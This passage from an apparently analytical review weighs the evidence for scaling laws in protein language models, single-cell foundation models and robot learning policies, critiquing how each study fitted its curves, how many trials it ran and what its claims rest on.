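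This is a level 4 result. It also supports a narrow level 5 claim about structure, because contact precision is a task metric. The 6-billion-parameter model is the cleanest test of the trend, since the team trained the two smaller models past the compute-optimal point. The trend is a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain takes several times more compute than the last, although Biohub describes the gains as "non-diminishing". The trend must eventually flatten because precision cannot exceed 100%.

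ESM2 had levelled off on the same kind of test. In slides on the ESMC preprint, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, Yoo attributes this plateau to ESM2's training set of about 50 million sequences, compared with 2.8 billion for ESMC. That agrees with what Cheng and colleagues found when they trained repeatedly on UniRef50. More data seems to have removed the plateau for structure but not for zero-shot fitness. ProGen3 also trained on billions of proteins, and its largest models still ranked mutations worse than its medium-sized ones.

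### Generation and laboratory data

Supporters of larger models also argue that zero-shot ranking is the wrong test for a model meant to design proteins. Bhatnagar and colleagues used ProGen3 models of different sizes to generate new proteins, then tested the proteins in the laboratory. The larger models produced viable proteins from a much wider range of protein families. Profluent's *Introducing ProGen3* calls this "the first real-world evidence that scaling laws exist for protein design".

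The laboratory result supports a level 1 claim on a measure that matters to users. The fitted laws describe how to divide compute in training, not how many designs will work, so the result is not a scaling law for design. Producing proteins from more families is also different from producing a better version of one protein. A larger model can store information about more families, so we would expect it to produce proteins from more of them even if it models each one no better.

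Bhatnagar and colleagues report a second advantage. When they trained ProGen3 further on laboratory measurements, the larger models improved more in both fitness prediction and generation. This fits Hou and colleagues' explanation, since a model that learns from measurements no longer has to rely on raw likelihood. It seems to conflict with the results of Li, Amini and colleagues, who also used measurements but mostly found no scaling. They kept the models fixed and stopped at 650 million parameters, whereas the ProGen3 team adjusted the models and went up to 46 billion. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

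Two papers from late 2026 suggest that much of the available improvement could come from changing how researchers use the models. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) applied one add-on method to 71 existing model configurations. All of them scored higher on ProteinGym, by 0.068 on average. The best system scored 0.556, beating the previous record by 0.038 without using a larger protein model.

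*Linear Fitness Subspace in Protein Language Models Enables Sample-Efficient Directed Evolution* (2026) argues that zero-shot scoring captures only part of what a model has learned about a mutation. In its tests, the best zero-shot method, ProSST, had an average correlation of 0.597. The version of ProSST that Hou and colleagues used has only 110 million parameters. Fitting a simple predictor to measurements of 5% of the variants (150 in an experiment with 3,000) raised the correlation to 0.686, and fitting it to half raised the correlation to 0.825.

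Such comparisons need care, because random splits can put mutations at the same position in both the training and test data. Spinner and colleagues found that a basic sequence encoding, with no language model, scored well on random splits but close to zero when they kept training and test positions separate. To find out whether larger models learn more from laboratory data, a team could give models of every size in one family the same 150 measurements, test them only on positions absent from those measurements, and include networks with random parameters as a control.

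## Judging the claims for single-cell models

Nearly every cell in the body carries the same genes but uses only some of them at any time. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies for each gene in individual cells, and researchers have assembled counts from more than 100 million cells. Developers train transformers on these counts, hoping to predict, for example, how a cell will respond when a drug blocks one of its genes.

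Researchers disagree about whether single-cell models improve with scale, partly because their studies varied different factors and measured different outcomes. The best-designed study found that loss falls predictably with both model size and amount of data, at least for small models. The evidence that scale helps predict the effects of altering a gene is much weaker, and in one benchmark simple linear methods did as well as the large models.

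### What the models predict

The data for one cell are a list of about 20,000 counts, most of them zero. A zero can mean that the cell was not using the gene or that the measurement missed its RNA. Developers turn these lists into training tasks in several ways:

- **Naming hidden genes:** Geneformer, the model that Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, scaled up, receives a cell's genes ranked by how active they are compared with their usual level. It predicts which genes belong in the 15% of places that are hidden.
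- **Estimating hidden values:** Kendiukhov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, trained models to predict the activity of hidden genes as a number, with squared error as the loss.
- **Continuing a series of cells:** Sharipov, Mukhtarov and Molybog (2026), in *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation*, compressed each cell into eight codes, each with 256 possible values. Their transformer reads the codes of 32 cells of the same type and predicts each next code.

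These losses are in different units, so we can't compare their sizes. None of them measures performance on perturbation prediction, the task drug developers care about most. In a perturbation experiment, a laboratory switches a gene on or off in some cells and compares them with untouched control cells. A useful model would predict the difference without the experiment.

### What each study varied

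Sharipov's team compared its design with six recent studies. One was a large sceptical study by DenAdel, Hughes and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the role of pretraining dataset size and diversity*. None of the six had fitted a joint law to a grid in which model size and data varied independently, so none could separate the effect of model size from that of data. The table summarises the comparison and adds a position paper by Dibaeinia and colleagues that Sharipov's team also discusses. C2S-Scale, Tahoe-x1 and X-Cell are families of single-cell models.

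| Study | What varied | Range | Loss or task | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Model size (5 sizes) | 38 to 316 million parameters | Loss on hidden genes | Power law, no exponent in the text |
| C2S-Scale | Model size (4 sizes) | 410 million to 27 billion | Perturbation task at two sizes only | No law fitted |
| Tahoe-x1 | Size and data together (3 sizes) | 70 million to 3 billion | Perturbation task, using a separate model | No law fitted |
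| Kendiukhov | Model size (6 sizes) | 534 to 101 million | Squared error on hidden genes | Power law with a floor |
| X-Cell | Model size (5 sizes) | 83 million to 3.1 billion | Perturbation training loss and gene responses | Power law for loss; gene responses level off near 1.6 billion |
| DenAdel and colleagues | Amount and diversity of data | Up to 22.2 million cells | Biological tasks | Early plateau, no clear data law |
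| Dibaeinia and colleagues | Number of settings in which the model saw each perturbation | One model design | Perturbation effects | Variety matters more than the number of cells |
| Sharipov and colleagues | Size and data independently | 1.3 to 84 million parameters, 38 to 362 million cells | Loss on the next code | Joint law with a floor |

The power laws in the last column are all for loss, and the plateaus are all for performance on biological tasks. X-Cell shows both within one family of models.

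The Geneformer result is a level 2 claim over a short range, since the largest model is only about eight times the size of the smallest. Chen and colleagues trained each model on a tenth of their 104 million cells. They used the same maximum learning rate for all five sizes and half the usual batch size for one of them, so tuning may have affected the slope.

*EVA* (2026), by the Scienta team, reports that loss follows a power law in compute, falling 7% for each tenfold increase, with no plateau up to 300 million parameters. This is weak evidence about single-cell models. The data are mostly bulk measurements, which average over many cells in a tissue sample, and single-cell data entered only as 9,714 averaged profiles, which made up a tenth of the training input. The network also grew from one layer to 32, so its shape changed along with its size.

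### The size-by-data grid

Sharipov and colleagues trained five model sizes on various amounts of data, for 22 combinations in all. They kept the ratio of width to depth constant and drew every training set from the same pool of cells, with the same mix of tissues and cell types. Their fitted law is

L = 2.90 + 20,500/N^0.81 + 4,280/D^0.57

D is the number of cells the model processes in training. Increasing parameters tenfold cuts the size term by 85%, and increasing cells tenfold cuts the data term by 73%. The best use of a hundred times the compute would be to train a model about 7 times as large on about 15 times as many cells.

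The curve fits closely, with an R² of 0.977, but the paper gives no error margins for the exponents or the floor. The fitted law gives a loss of 2.96 for the largest model trained on the most data, and unlimited growth in both would lower it by only about 2%, to the floor. As with any short series of model sizes, a lower floor with smaller exponents might fit nearly as well and leave more room for improvement. The floor also depends on the compression into eight codes, which discards detail that no transformer can recover. A different compression would give a different loss.

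The team kept four runs out of the fit and predicted each one's loss to within 0.5%. None of these models was larger than those in the fit. The hardest test was a model with 20.5 million parameters that processed 1.01 billion cells, 2.8 times the maximum in the fit. Its predicted loss was 2.960 and its measured loss was 2.948. The error of 0.012 is about 0.4% of the measured loss, but a quarter of the distance between that loss and the fitted floor. Because the measured loss was lower than predicted, the true floor may also be lower than the fitted one, though one run is not enough to establish that.

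A held-out run with a larger model would be a better test. The law predicts that a model with 840 million parameters, trained on the same data, would have a loss only about 0.007 lower than the 84-million-parameter model. That difference is smaller than the law's typical error within the grid. A clearly larger drop would show that the law's floor is too high.

### Whether small models explain the plateaus

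Sharipov and colleagues argue that some researchers mistook a capacity bottleneck for a lack of data scaling. If a team adds data without enlarging the model, the data term in their scaling law shrinks until it is smaller than the model-size term. The loss then levels off, and the team may conclude that more data is useless when it needs a larger model.

| Parameters | 38 million cells | 362 million cells | Unlimited cells |
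|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 3.33 | 3.18 | 3.13 |
| 10.5 million | 3.15 | 3.00 | 2.94 |
| 84 million | 3.11 | 2.96 | 2.91 |

Sharipov and colleagues are right that the smallest model's loss would level off, at about 3.13. But they also say that a small model lacks the capacity to use more data, and their formula does not support this. It adds separate terms for model size and data, so going from 38 million to 362 million cells lowers the loss by 0.15 at every model size. To show that capacity is a bottleneck, they would need a formula in which the benefit of data depends on model size, and evidence that it fits better.

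The law also doesn't predict a plateau at the amount of data DenAdel and colleagues used. At 22.2 million cells, the data term is about 0.28, which is larger than the size term for any model with more than about a million parameters, so more data should still have lowered the loss noticeably. The constants will differ for other designs, but too little model capacity is not the obvious explanation for the plateau.

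It fits the other two sceptical results even less well. X-Cell's predicted gene responses stopped improving as the model grew while the data stayed fixed, which would suggest a shortage of data rather than capacity. Dibaeinia and colleagues found that, at equal numbers of cells, models recovered a perturbation's effects better when they had seen it in more settings. The number of cells alone was only weakly related to success.

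Sharipov and colleagues accept a simpler way to reconcile the studies, which is that loss can follow a scaling law while performance on biological tasks barely improves.

### Kendiukhov's two settings and the floor

Kendiukhov compared a data-rich setting (200,000 cells and 512 genes) with a data-limited one (10,000 cells and 1,024 genes). Loss fell with model size in the data-rich setting, with an exponent of 0.27 in the main fit, but not in the data-limited one, where the exponent was 0.009. Kendiukhov concludes that scaling appears only when there is enough data.

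That is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it. The two settings differ in the number of genes as well as cells, as Kendiukhov acknowledges. Training lengths also varied in the data-limited setting, where some runs stopped within 400 steps, while the main runs in the other setting lasted 60,000. Training on 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 cells with the same 512 genes would isolate the effect of the amount of data.

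The data-rich setting has three seeds per size, which makes it possible to check the fitted law, 1.444 + 2.153·N^(−0.266), against the noise.

| Parameters | Measured squared error | Fitted law |
|---|---|---|
| 534 | 2.07–2.14 | 1.85 |
| 9,937 | 1.59–1.61 | 1.63 |
| 133,000 | 1.51–1.58 | 1.54 |
| 859,000 | 1.47–1.52 | 1.50 |
| 19 million | 1.46–1.51 | 1.47 |
| 101 million | 1.47–1.54 | 1.46 |

About four-fifths of the improvement comes from the first increase in model size, and the smallest model is so simple that Kendiukhov calls it uninformative about scaling. The scaling law's prediction for that model is off by more than 10%. From 859,000 parameters upwards, the ranges overlap so much that the data show no reliable benefit from size.

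The fitting method makes the floor of 1.444 doubtful. Kendiukhov tried many floors, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the remaining loss for each, and kept the floor with the highest R². The search only covered floors up to 99% of the lowest measured loss, or about 1.445, so this limit may have determined the result. An ordinary least-squares fit to the midpoints of the measured ranges gives a floor of about 1.50, which is only 4% higher, but an exponent of about 0.6, which is more than double Kendiukhov's.

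Even an accurate estimate of the floor would apply only to this setup. The models made nearly 11 passes over the same 180,000 training cells, so a shortage of data may account for part of the floor. They also all used the same learning rate, which may have been wrong for the largest models.

Kendiukhov converts the floor into 2.30 bits of uncertainty per hidden gene, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. Two calculations agree on this figure, but Kendiukhov notes that both start from the same squared errors. The figure also depends on the units, so it does not measure how unpredictable genes are. Doubling every expression value would add one bit without changing anything about the cells.

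### Plateaus and simple baselines

The largest body of evidence for doubting these claims comes from DenAdel and colleagues, who trained 400 models and evaluated them in 6,400 experiments, both as trained and after further training on specific tasks. Performance tended to level off when the models had been trained on only a fraction of the data in current training sets.

*Assessing Scale and Predictive Diversity in Models for Single-Cell Transcriptomics* also found that lower loss did not consistently make models more useful. In models based on Geneformer, more training data improved the prediction of hidden genes but did not consistently improve performance on other tasks, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones.

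In *Towards a knowledge-enhanced single-cell foundation model*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and varied the amount of data. With ordinary training, performance levelled off at about half of their 358,134 profiles. When they also trained the model to predict written descriptions of the cells and regulatory links between genes, performance rose by an average of 28.8% across four amounts of data. Each profile averages many cells, so the plateau does not correspond to a particular number of cells. The gain still suggests that the training task can limit these models more than the amount of data does.

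Tests that are too easy could explain some plateaus in cell-type classification. *Saturation in Single-Cell Foundation Model Benchmarks Signals Identifiability Failure, Not Solved Capability* points out that leading models now classify cell types with accuracies above 85–95%, where a test can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. But in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, Geneformer and another large model, scGPT, were worse at grouping cells by type than selecting the genes that vary most. An easy test would produce ties, so it cannot explain why the large models did worse.

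The most serious objection concerns predicting the effects of perturbations, such as switching off genes. Drug Target Review describes a benchmark in *Nature Methods* in which deep-learning methods, including single-cell foundation models, did not beat simple linear baselines. For example, if switching off gene A lowers the activity of a third gene by 1 unit and switching off gene B lowers it by 2, an additive baseline predicts a fall of 3 when both are off. This prediction is wrong only when A and B interact, so a large model would have to do better in those cases to be useful.

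Some results are better. Zhang and colleagues fed their model's description of each gene into GEARS, an existing neural network for predicting perturbations, and got lower errors than GEARS achieved alone. But GEARS is not a linear method, so improving on it does not answer the objection about linear methods. The gain also came from a different training task rather than from scale. In *EVA*, the score for perturbation tasks rose from 0.511 to 0.544 as the model grew from 7 to 60 million parameters, then only to 0.547 at 300 million. All three scores were far above the paper's statistical baseline of 0.171, so a large model can be useful for such tasks even if further growth adds little.

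### Would a law for loss answer the objection?

A scaling law for loss would address the sceptics' doubts only if lower loss led to better predictions of perturbations. Sharipov and colleagues compared loss with the quality of generated cells at ten checkpoints of one small model. As loss fell from 3.61 to 3.09, the correlation between the average profiles of generated and real cells rose from 0.947 to 0.960. Real cells passed through the same compression scored 0.964, so the model had little room to improve even at the first checkpoint. The test involved no perturbations, and checkpoints from one run cannot show how a larger model would perform.

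However, they also tracked the loss on unperturbed control cells from a perturbation benchmark during training. This loss fell at first, then rose for the rest of the run and ended above where it started, while the loss used for the scaling law kept falling. This happened at every model size and amount of data in the grid. They suggest that the model increasingly fitted the broad mix of tissues in its training data at the expense of the narrow set of cell lines in the benchmark. Further training on perturbation data might reverse the rise, but they have not yet reported testing this.

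A convincing study would pretrain a model for each combination of model size and amount of data, fine-tune all of them on the same perturbation experiments, and plot their errors beside that of a linear baseline. It should test the models on genes and cell types absent from the training data and score the predicted changes in expression rather than the whole expression profile. If a perturbation changes 100 of 18,080 genes, a model that predicts no change is right about more than 99% of them.

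For loss, the field has reached level 3 with one model design, at sizes up to 84 million parameters. The evidence for level 4 is slight because no held-out model was larger than those in the fit. For perturbation prediction, even the level 1 claim that larger models do better is still disputed.

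## Judging the claims for robotics

Many robotics researchers now train a neural network, called a policy, to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. In imitation learning, the policy learns from recordings of people doing the task. Since 2024, research groups and companies have reported scaling laws for such policies, and some have used these laws to predict how well a policy would perform if trained on far more data than they had.

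Robots are getting better, and more varied training data helps, but the evidence for a scaling law is much weaker. The smoothest curves show how well a model predicts recorded movements, which does not always indicate whether a robot will succeed. Curves for success rates usually rest on a handful of dataset sizes and few trials. None of the main studies has forecast a success rate for a larger run and then confirmed it.

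### Why robot results are noisy

For each robot trial, someone has to arrange the objects, watch the attempt and reset the scene, so many papers report only 10 or 20 trials per task. Suppose a policy succeeds in 16 of 20. *LLMs as MDP Designers* gives a standard formula for the uncertainty, the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 20, the interval runs from 58% to 92%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) shows that a policy that fails all 10 of its trials has an interval from 0% to 28%. An increase from zero to two successes in 10 trials is therefore weak evidence of a new ability.

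Neighbouring points on a scaling curve may differ only by chance. Suppose a policy trained on half as much data succeeded in 13 of 20 trials rather than 16. If the two policies were equally good, chance would still produce a gap of three or more successes over a third of the time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials per task for conclusions about single tasks, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%.

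This noise also makes the fitted exponent uncertain. For a policy that fails 20% of the time, 20 trials give a standard error of 9 points, or 45% of the failure rate, compared with noise of 1% or 2% in the ladders from earlier sections. Suppose a team tests four amounts of data spanning a factor of 64, and the true failure rate falls from 50% to 16%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.28. With 20 trials per point, the 95% margin on the fitted exponent is about ±0.25, so the team could only barely rule out that data has no effect.

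Additional trials provide less evidence when they resemble each other. *Physical AI* notes that a shared setup or operator can make results correlated. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, adds that a claim about new objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of trials. For example, if a robot attempts a task five times with each of eight cups, the sample size for a claim about new cups is eight, not 40.

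Researchers can get more information from each trial by giving partial credit. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a way to compare policies using graded scores and stop testing as soon as the evidence is sufficient. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which establishing a difference took 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 trials with a continuous score.

Success rates also depend heavily on the test. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, lists results for π0.5, a widely used robot model. The model succeeded 62% of the time on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, but 17% of the time on the larger and harder RoboCasa365. A laboratory's choice of tasks can therefore affect the success rate more than a large increase in data.

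Collecting that data is slow too. The most direct method is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through each task. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists the main public collections. DROID took 50 people 12 months to collect 350 hours, while AgiBot World used 100 robots to collect 2,976 hours. Many teams now record people using handheld grippers or wearing cameras instead, which costs less but requires the model to handle the difference between a human hand and a robot's.

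### What a pooled exponent means

Researchers can combine small, noisy studies, as Sartor and Thompson (2024) did in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*. They searched 327 papers and found that 13% included some comparison across scales. They then fitted a power law with a floor to the failure rate in each of the 214 comparisons that had at least three points. The average exponent was 0.276 for data, 0.246 for model size and 0.141 for compute.

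Many of these fits are weak evidence for a power law because they use only three points, too few to test a formula with three fitted parameters. The power law had a median R² of 0.93, against 0.60 for a straight line, but it also had one more parameter to fit the data with. The typical comparison across amounts of data covered only a tenfold range.

Selection probably makes the average exponent too high. Sartor and Thompson analysed only exponents that implied improvement with diminishing returns, which excluded 13% of the comparisons, including any where performance got worse with scale. If scale had no effect and noise alone scattered the exponents around zero with a standard deviation of 0.13, dropping every result where performance got worse would leave an average of about 0.10. The real bias is probably smaller, since that would exclude about half the comparisons and they excluded far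 fewer. But when they also removed poor fits, the average for model size rose from 0.246 to 0.331. They also acknowledge that researchers tend to report the tasks on which their models succeed.

Even without selection, an average exponent can mislead when tasks differ. For example, two tasks might both start with an 80% failure rate and have no floor, but one has an exponent of 0.1 and the other 0.5.

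| Data | Task with exponent 0.1 | Task with exponent 0.5 | True average | Forecast from average exponent, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 100× | 50% | 8% | 29% | 20% |
| 10,000× | 32% | 0.8% | 16% | 5% |

The pooled forecast describes neither task and is too optimistic about their average, because the harder task soon accounts for nearly all the failures.

The real studies differ at least as much. The average data exponent was 0.389 for tasks the robots had trained on and 0.155 for unfamiliar ones. A tenfold increase in data would remove 59% of the reducible failures on the trained tasks and 30% on the unfamiliar ones. The two groups come from different comparisons, so the gap may partly reflect the tasks themselves.

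The published margin on the data exponent, 0.236 to 0.317, is also too narrow for a general claim. About 20 papers supplied the data comparisons with three or more points, and one paper supplied all 24 compute comparisons, so many results share a laboratory, a robot and a method. Sartor and Thompson say they did not aim to predict performance. Their collection supports the level 1 claim that more data and larger models usually help, but it does not justify using the exponent of 0.276 to forecast a particular robot's performance.

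### Variety and repetition

The most careful study of real robots is *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025). To study scaling, the researchers recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran more than 15,000 robot trials. They concentrated on two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, and varied the number of training objects and environments from 1 to 32.

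The researchers tested every policy on objects or in places that were not in its training data. Testers scored each step of a task out of three points. To limit the testers' bias, the policies were run in random order from identical starting positions. The researchers then fitted a power law to the gap between the average score and a perfect score.

| What increased | Exponent, pouring water | Exponent, placing a mouse |
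|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Environments | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Environments and objects together | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Variety mattered far more than repetition. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per environment-object pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. Spreading demonstrations over more environments also helped. For placing a mouse, four objects in one environment gave a score of 0.31, while one object in each of four environments gave 0.58 with about the same number of demonstrations. A scaling law in hours or demonstrations alone would not capture this, because a team can record more hours without adding new environments or objects.

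Lin and colleagues used their results to plan data collection for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in an afternoon, and the trained policies succeeded in about 90% of trials in eight new environments. This is good evidence that their approach to data collection works beyond the tasks it was derived from, though the experiment did not test the fitted curves.

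The curves are a tentative level 3 claim. Each is fitted to six points, and the team left out a floor because six were too few to justify a third fitted number. Their law for placing a mouse implies that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, 37 times as many as they had, and they did not test that forecast. If imperfect grippers or cameras caused even a 2% loss in score that more data could not remove, the policy would never reach 0.99.

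### Laws for predicting actions

Researchers can avoid the noise of robot trials by measuring how well a model predicts recorded actions. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) took this approach. Its data was mostly 8.6 years of human play in a video game, plus 14 days of robot-arm recordings. Some models imitated the players' actions, while others, called world models, predicted the next image.

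They found power laws like those for language, but the best way to spend compute varied widely. The best model size grows as C^a, where C is compute, and the table gives the exponent a as estimated by two methods. One fits a line to the best runs at each compute budget, and the other fits a formula to all the training curves.

| Task and image format | From the best runs | From the formula |
|---|---|---|
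| World model, 256 tokens per image | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| World model, 540 tokens per image | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Imitation, 540 tokens per image | not available | 0.32 |
| Imitation, one continuous code per image | 0.66 | 0.47 |

When compute increases a hundredfold, the optimal model size grows about 4 times with an exponent of 0.32 and 21 times with an exponent of 0.66. Part of this difference comes from the fitting method, since the two methods give different exponents for the last row. The rest seems to come from what the model predicts. In the third row, each step has 540 image tokens and 16 action tokens, and only the action tokens count towards the loss. Pearce and colleagues imitated this with small text models by scoring one character in 16 and sorting the answers into two broad classes, and the exponent fell from 0.63 to 0.15.

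The team also trained a world model with 894 million parameters, using ten times the compute of the runs in the fit, and got results close to the forecast. This is some level 4 evidence, but it covers predicting images in a game. On the robot data, their tests of different image formats used world models with fewer than a million parameters. An exponent from one robot model is therefore a poor guide to the exponent of another that represents images or actions differently.

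Researchers disagree about whether such a law would help predict robot success. Lin and colleagues found that action error on held-out data often did not track real performance. Pearce and colleagues think such mismatches arise when models train repeatedly on small datasets. They reanalysed an earlier study that trained models on fresh data from simple games, and found correlations stronger than −0.94 between loss and game score.

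Fresh data would not remove every mismatch. Suppose half the demonstrators steer one unit left of an obstacle and half steer one unit right. A policy that always goes left is right half the time and two units off otherwise, so its average squared error is 2. A policy that drives straight into the obstacle is one unit off every time, so its average squared error is only 1. Measures that compare whole distributions of actions can detect this problem, but squared error remains common in robot scaling studies.

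### Learning from human video

In 2026 several teams tested whether robots benefit from large amounts of first-person video of people working with their hands. The best-known result comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA, where Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained models on five amounts of video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. The error in predicting human hand and wrist movements fell along the line

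L = 0.024 − 0.003·ln D

with an R² of 0.9983. They define D as hours, but the formula would then give a negative squared error at 20,000 hours, so D is probably in thousands of hours.

Even with that correction, the line reaches zero error at about 3 million hours, so it must eventually bend. A power law with an exponent of 0.16 stays within 1.5% of the line at all five sizes, but at a million hours it predicts about 2.5 times as much error as the line does. We therefore can't tell from the near-perfect R² which curve is right.

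The robot results are more persuasive. Models trained on 1,000 hours of video and then on robot demonstrations had an average completion score of 0.30 on difficult tasks such as sorting cards, compared with 0.71 for models that started with 20,000 hours. Zheng and colleagues generally used two seeds and 10 trials per seed for each of five tasks, so a rise this large is unlikely to be due to chance. They also report that prediction error closely tracks the robot's score, but with only five amounts of data, any two measures that improve steadily will be strongly correlated. A better test would compare models trained on the same amount of data but with different prediction errors.

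Other studies find smaller gains or measure something else. *Motus2* (2026) fitted a similar line to results from four amounts of video, again for human movements. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) tested four real tasks with 20 trials each, and success rose with each increase in video, from none to 7,831 hours. Ma and colleagues measured the error in predicting a robot's actions on unfamiliar tasks. Going from 100 to 5,000 hours of video cut this error by only 13%.

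Ma and colleagues also replaced the human video with the same number of hours of robot recordings, and improvement on unfamiliar tasks stalled. They attribute this to the narrower range of scenes and activities in robot data, which fits what Lin's team found about variety. By contrast, *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports "no signs of saturation" with 20,000 hours of robot data from nine types of robot. The studies used different data and tests, so both results could be right.

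The best-controlled study, *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), has the most mixed results. It varied the amount of human video from about 18 to 1,850 hours while keeping the robot data, the number of training steps and each robot source's share of the training fixed. It trained three seeds each of a vision-language-action model, which builds on a network already trained on images and text, and a world-action model, which also predicts future video.

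More video cut the error in predicting where a robot's wrist would move by 10% to 20%. It did not consistently improve predictions of wrist rotation or fingertip position, which matter most for delicate work. A team that reported only wrist position would have found a clean trend and missed the lack of consistent improvement in the other two measures.

In simulated kitchen tasks, success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the other, with 240 trials per rate. If the trials are independent, each gain is about 1.2 or 1.3 standard errors, and pooling the two models raises this to about 1.8. The rise is plausible but not firmly established. The variety of video sources had a much clearer effect. Wrist error was 2.8 to 5.7 times higher when Yuan and colleagues trained on a single source of human video than when they trained on a similar amount from several sources.

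### Larger robot models

Fewer teams have varied model size. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* highlights its more than 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers, but its scaling experiments used 20,000 hours. The team tested its models on four household tasks in unseen places. With model size fixed, success rose from 26% without training on the recordings to 53% with an eighth of those hours and 75% with all of them. Models with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters succeeded 61%, 75% and 79% of the time.

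The order of the results supports a level 1 claim for both data and size. The last increase in size is hard to interpret, because reliably distinguishing 75% from 79% takes about 1,700 trials per model. Prediction error also differed less between the three sizes than between amounts of data, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* suggests that data was the main limit.

Much larger models can still help. *ScaleVLA* (2026) connected an existing vision-language model with 552 billion parameters to a smaller network that controls the robot. On four simulated benchmarks, performance rose with the size of the vision-language model. On a real robot, the largest version inserted a charger more reliably than the 2-billion-parameter version. But the larger vision-language models may also have had more or better training, so size may not explain the whole gain.

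The effect of enlarging a model also depends on which part grows, and a single parameter count would not show this. When Lin and colleagues enlarged the network that processes images, the score for pouring water rose from 0.66 to 0.81 and then to 0.90. When they enlarged the network that generates movements, the score rose from 0.88 to 0.90 and then fell to 0.83.

### Generalist's claims

Generalist, an American robotics company, has made the boldest claims. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced a model trained on 270,000 hours of real manipulation data, far more than any public robot dataset contained. The company reported that models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept learning. It called this a "phase transition" in the models' capacity.

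The reported sizes place any change somewhere between 1 and 6 billion parameters, although some readers have taken this as a threshold near 7 billion. The improvement could equally be gradual. Testing models with 2, 3 and 4 billion parameters would help settle this, as would evidence that the team had tuned the smallest models properly. The Xiaomi team saw no such threshold between 2.6 and 10.5 billion parameters, although it used less than a tenth of the data.

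Generalist also reported that error after further training on a task follows a power law, L(D) = (D_c/D)^α, where D is the amount of pretraining data. The company says it can use this law to forecast a model's performance on handling clothes after pretraining on a billion recorded movements. The law describes errors in predicting the next action, not the robot's success rate. It also implies that error approaches zero as D grows, but people handle the same shirt in different ways, so no model can predict every choice.

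The company published the formula, charts of the trends, and robot comparisons in which the evaluators did not know which model they were testing. The text of the announcement does not give the fitted values of D_c and α, their margins of error, or the number of robot trials. Without the fitted values, outsiders cannot calculate a forecast and check it.

In April 2026, Generalist announced GEN-1, trained on over 500,000 hours of data. Average success was 19% for models without pretraining, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for GEN-1. These figures match the averages across the three tasks for which the company gives separate results: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. The company acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach 99% on every task it was tried on.

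The jump is impressive, but it doesn't test the GEN-0 law. Data grew by a factor of about 1.9, while failures fell from 36% to 1%. If data alone had caused this, the exponent would be almost 6, many times higher than any in the robot studies above. The company also increased compute, changed its training methods, added learning from trial and error, and improved how the model runs on the robot. Those changes probably account for much of the gain, but the published results don't show how much each contributed.

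The third model, announced in August 2026 in Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting a few seconds. It succeeded 59% of the time on ten simple tasks, and 83% after ten more training steps on five minutes of data per task. Prediction error kept falling over more than eight months of training, but the team changed the model's design and methods during that time, so the improvement can't be attributed to scale alone.

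No outside group appears to have published a test of any of the three models. Generalist opened GEN-1 to early-access partners, whose results could eventually provide such a test. The venture capital firm Radical Ventures compared GEN-1.5 to GPT-3 and called it "a parallel milestone for robotics", but it repeated only Generalist's own results.

### Better robots and a tested law

Evidence that robots are improving does not depend on any of these curves. Generalist reports that GEN-1 folded boxes 200 times in a row without human intervention. If every fold succeeded, and the company did not pick the streak from a longer record, the success rate in that setting is very likely above 98%. Xiaomi's model raised the best score on RoboCasa365 from 46.6% to 57.4%. More than a scaling exponent, a factory manager deciding whether to buy a robot needs results like these on the factory's own tasks.

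A company that wants to justify collecting ten times more data needs a scaling law, and to test one it would have to forecast the success rate of a held-out run and have an independent laboratory carry out the trials. The models should differ greatly in how much data they were trained on, because a small change in the failure rate takes many more trials to detect. If the failure rate starts at 20% and falls as a power law in the amount of data with an exponent of 0.28, doubling the data lowers it to about 16.5%, and detecting that change reliably takes roughly 1,900 trials of each model. Increasing the data tenfold lowers it to about 10.5%, which takes only about 230 trials of each model to detect.

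## Weighing thin scaling evidence in a forecast

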